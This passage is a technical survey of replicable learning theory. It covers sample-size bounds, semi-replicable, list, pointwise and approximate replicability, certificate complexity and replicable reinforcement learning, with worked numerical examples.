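Zhang (2026), in *Strictly Replicable Realizable Learning*, settled it: the exponent is 2 if the learner has to work for every input distribution and 3/2 if it knows the distribution. For an unknown distribution, the number of examples needed is proportional to

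((ln|H|)² / ρ² + ln(1/β)) / α,

where α is the permitted error and β the probability of exceeding it. Svendsen and co-authors had conjectured that 1/ρ would be enough in place of 1/ρ². That is true only when the learner knows the distribution.

Zhang's hard example shows why replicability needs more data when the distribution is unknown. Most of the data consist of one uninformative input, and the rest are d rare inputs whose frequencies vary from source to source. As an input's frequency falls to zero and rises again, its label can switch from 0 to 1 without any sudden change in the data. Near the switch, the input is so rare that its label hardly affects accuracy, yet both runs must still give it the same label. Borderline cases therefore arise as they did with the coin, even though every label is correct.

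The constants in the sample-size bounds could matter as much as the exponents. With ln|H| = 100 and α = ρ = 0.1, the formula for Zhang's learner gives 1.28 billion examples, while an ordinary learner with 99% confidence needs about 1,050. The constants in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of nearly 500 million, so the number of examples actually needed may be far below a billion.

Teams that don't know the input distribution can share some unlabelled data instead. Hopkins and colleagues call a learner **semi-replicable** if two runs return the same model when they share a random string and a pool of unlabelled inputs but use separate labelled samples. For the bank's thresholds, 100 shared transaction amounts divide the line into 101 intervals, and both runs need to consider only thresholds at those amounts. This works for every class with finite VC dimension d. It takes about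 d/α shared inputs and d²/(ρ²α²) labelled examples per run, so it removes the impossibility but not the quadratic growth in labelled examples.

### A recurring output or a short list

The remaining relaxations change what has to match. Bun, Livni and Moran used one of these, **global stability**, as a step towards privacy. It requires that, for every source, some single output occur with probability at least η. The runs share nothing, but they may rarely agree. If the most common output has probability 10%, two runs match between 1% and 10% of the time.

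Even a low η can imply that the repeated rule is accurate. Suppose a learner never makes training errors and returns one particular rule on 1% of samples of size 1,000. If that rule has error α, it fits such a sample perfectly with probability (1 − α)^1000. The learner returns the rule only when it fits perfectly, so this probability must be at least 0.01, which means α is at most 0.46%.

**List replicability** instead requires nearly every output to come from a list of L accurate models, where the list depends on the source but not on the sample. A team can publish its list, and others can check whether their own results are on it. L = 2 is enough for estimating a single rate. For example, if the true fraud rate is 0.30, a team that estimates it to within 0.02 and rounds to the nearest multiple of 0.04 returns either 0.28 or 0.32.

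#### Why d coins need d + 1 answers

Rounding ten rates separately could produce 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. In *List and Certificate Complexities in Replicable Learning*, Dixon, Pavan and colleagues (2023) reduced this to 11, or d + 1 for d rates.

With two coins, every pair of biases is a point in a square, and rounding divides the square into tiles. In an ordinary grid, four tiles meet at each corner, so a pair of biases near a corner can lead to four answers. Staggering the tiles like bricks in a wall reduces this to three. Dixon and colleagues use the equivalent arrangement of cubes in d dimensions, where a small enough region touches at most d + 1 cubes. The region's width shrinks in proportion to 1/d, so the estimates must be d times as precise, which takes d² times as many tosses of each coin.

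No learner can succeed with a list of only d answers. Colour each point of the cube by the learner's most common answer there. Because the answers are accurate, no colour can stretch from one side of the cube to the opposite side. A topological result related to Sperner's lemma then implies that d + 1 colours meet at some point. All points near it produce almost the same samples, so the learner keeps giving all d + 1 answers there.

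A shared random string can reduce the list to one answer by moving the tiles. Dixon and colleagues call the number of random bits the runs must share the **certificate complexity**. For ten coins and a 1% failure rate, 10 bits are enough (log₂(10/0.01), rounded up). However, the number of tosses per coin now grows with the inverse square of the failure rate. Ignoring constants, that is more than a thousand times as many tosses here as the list requires.

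#### Stability is one over the list size

Chase and colleagues proved that the best achievable η for a class is exactly 1/L, where L is the length of the shortest possible list. One direction is simple, because if three models account for nearly all outputs, one of them must appear at least about a third of the time.

For the other direction, suppose a learner returns some accurate model 31% of the time. A new learner can run it on many fresh samples and return any accurate model that appears in more than 28% of the runs. With enough runs, the 31% model will almost certainly qualify, and any model whose true frequency is below 25% almost certainly won't. At most three models can have a frequency above 25%, so the new learner almost always returns one of these. This raises η from 0.31 to about 1/3, the highest value possible for some classes.

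List size and Littlestone dimension can differ greatly. Chase and colleagues showed that a list of two is enough for thresholds over any finite number of points. But in *Local Borsuk-Ulam, Stability, and Replicability*, Chase, Chornomaz and colleagues (2023) found classes that need lists exponentially long in their Littlestone dimension.

Blondal, Hatami and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tight list replicability bounds via a novel sphere covering theorem* that a class of VC dimension d needs a list of at least d models at every permitted error below 50%, so accepting a less accurate learner does not lower this bound. Earlier proofs gave a lower bound of d only for errors below 1/d, and about half of d otherwise. For the class of all labellings of 100 points, the shortest list has exactly 100 models, even if they are barely better than guessing.

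Noisy labels are a more serious obstacle because, when no rule is perfect, only finite classes have a list whose length stays fixed as the permitted excess error shrinks. Blondal, Gao and colleagues showed that limiting the noise to, say, 1% doesn't help. Mixing enough copies of a single fixed example into any noisy source brings the noise below 1%, so a learner for slightly noisy data would also solve the general problem. If the list may grow as the excess error shrinks, the learnable classes are again those with finite Littlestone dimension.

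Without a shared string, a replicable learner for linear classifiers can need a long list of models. Suppose inputs have length 1 and every example is at least 0.1 from the boundary. The Littlestone dimension is then at most 1/0.1² = 100, however many features there are. Blondal, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Borsuk-Ulam and Replicable Learning of Large-Margin Halfspaces*, explain that the amount of data a replicable learner with a shared string needs therefore doesn't depend on the number of features. Without the string, the list grows with the number of features. By the 2026 result, it must have exactly 10,000 models for 10,000 features.

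### Agreement on each input or on most inputs

Hopkins and colleagues keep the shared string but no longer require the two models to be identical. They propose two looser conditions for runs on fresh samples:

- A learner is **ρ-pointwise replicable** if, for every fixed input, the two models give different predictions with probability at most ρ.
- A learner is **(ρ, γ)-approximately replicable** if the two models disagree on more than a share γ of inputs with probability at most ρ.

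Pointwise replicability limits the risk for each customer but allows some decisions to change in almost every rerun. If a bank has a million customers and ρ = 0.01, up to 10,000 of them could get a different decision on average. Approximate replicability limits the share of customers whose decisions change, but not the risk for any one customer. A learner could satisfy the definition with γ = 0.01 even if the same 1% of customers had their decisions reversed every time.

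A pointwise guarantee implies an approximate one. If pairs of runs disagree on at most 1% of inputs on average, then by Markov's inequality at most a tenth of pairs disagree on more than 10% of inputs.

#### A random cut-off for every input

One can make any learner pointwise replicable by training many models on separate samples and using the shared string to choose a cut-off between 0 and 1 for each input. The combined model predicts "spam" for an email if the fraction of models that classify it as spam is above that email's cut-off. With 200 models, the fractions in two runs typically differ by less than 0.05, so the cut-off falls between them, making the runs disagree, at most 5% of the time. Unlike a majority vote, this works even for emails on which the models are evenly split.

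The random cut-off sacrifices some of the accuracy that a vote can provide. If 60% of the models are right about an email, the combined model is right about it 60% of the time. There is also a problem with very common inputs. If a single newsletter makes up 20% of all mail, one unlucky cut-off adds 20 points to the error. Hopkins and colleagues treat common inputs separately. Their bound for noisy labels is therefore about

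d/(ρ²α²) + 1/(ρ²α⁴),

where d is the VC dimension and α the permitted excess error. With d = 10 and ρ = α = 0.1, the first term is 100,000 and the second is a million.

They asked whether the second term was necessary, and Zhang (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning*, proved that it isn't. Zhang's cut-offs all move around a circle at the same speed, each from its own random starting point, and the learner uses separate validation data to choose when to stop them. It picks the stopping time with shared randomness, in a way that changes little when the data change slightly. For countable sets of inputs, the optimal number of examples is proportional to

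d/(ρ²α²) + ln(1/β)/α².

The failure probability β appears in a separate term because the learner also trains an ordinary model as a fallback, which it returns only if that model is clearly better than the replicable one on validation data. The replicable model rarely fails, so the fallback rarely causes a mismatch between runs. Banihashem and colleagues divide the data similarly to make failures rarer in fully replicable learning.

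These looser conditions make it possible to learn classes that full replicability rules out, including thresholds over an infinite set of amounts. They also need less data, because the sample size grows with d rather than d², a factor of 100 when d = 100. When a perfect rule exists and ρ is a constant such as 0.01, approximate replicability needs about as much data as ordinary learning.

Both conditions still require shared randomness. Without it, a single input whose label is nearly a fair coin toss is enough to make a pointwise learner fail. Hopkins and colleagues also prove that, for any class with VC dimension at least 2, no accurate deterministic learner can guarantee agreement on even half of the inputs with 99% probability.

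### Many answers at once

Banihashem and colleagues' method for combining replicable analyses also works when the analyses need different amounts of data. For example, combining one analysis that needs 50,000 records with 99 that need 1,000 each requires about 149,000 records in total, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on ρ.

This saving is available only if the analyst fixes the whole set of analyses beforehand. Differential privacy's standard theorem on combining analyses gives the same saving even if the analyst hasn't planned them in advance.

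Reinforcement learning is an extreme case of one decision affecting the next. An agent moves between states by choosing actions, and its policy specifies an action for every state and time step. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, there are 4^200, or about 10^120, possible policies. Two actions in the same state are often almost equally good, so small differences in experience can lead an ordinary algorithm to any of a huge number of policies.

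Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the policies that reruns can produce to a manageable list. Their planner puts the actions in a fixed order and takes the first one whose estimated value is within a randomly drawn tolerance of the best. If the values were known exactly, the policy could change only when the tolerance passed the gap in value between some action and the best one. There are at most 10 × 4 × 20 = 800 such gaps, so there could be at most 801 policies.

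The agent also has to decide which states are too hard to reach to matter, which lengthens the list. For S states, A actions and H steps, a list on the order of S²AH² policies is proven to suffice, or 160,000 in this example. If every policy the agent tries along the way must also come from a predictable sequence, the number of possible sequences is on the order of S³AH³, or 32 million. A lower bound for highly accurate learners is 200 policies in this example, so the shortest possible list could be far shorter than 160,000. The researchers also added the planner to standard programs for simple control tasks and an Atari game, and report that it made the programs more stable.

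### Which form is closest to measured disagreement?

Approximate replicability comes closest to what practitioners measure, because γ limits the disagreement rate. If a company compares last month's fraud model with this month's and finds that they differ on 3% of transactions, that 3% is one sample of the quantity γ limits. List replicability doesn't limit how often the models on the list disagree, and full replicability allows no disagreement.

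Pointwise replicability is closer to what a customer would want to know because, as Cohen and colleagues emphasise, the guarantee applies to each individual separately. An overall disagreement rate of 3% could mean that every customer faces a 3% chance of a different decision, or that 6% of customers face a 50% chance and the rest face none. To check a pointwise guarantee, a company would have to retrain the model many times and calculate a disagreement rate for each customer.

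Most published disagreement rates come from retraining on the same data with a new seed, whereas the definitions of replicability require fresh data and a shared random string. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the two networks that came closest to meeting those conditions had the same initial weights but were trained on different photographs, and they disagreed on 35.4% of images. To reduce that to 5% with random cut-offs, a developer might need 200 models trained on 10,000 photographs each, or 2 million photographs in all, even for a yes-or-no label.

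The developer would also have to keep the random string, because two runs with different strings would disagree exactly as often as two single models. Sharing initial weights, by contrast, barely affected disagreement in that experiment.
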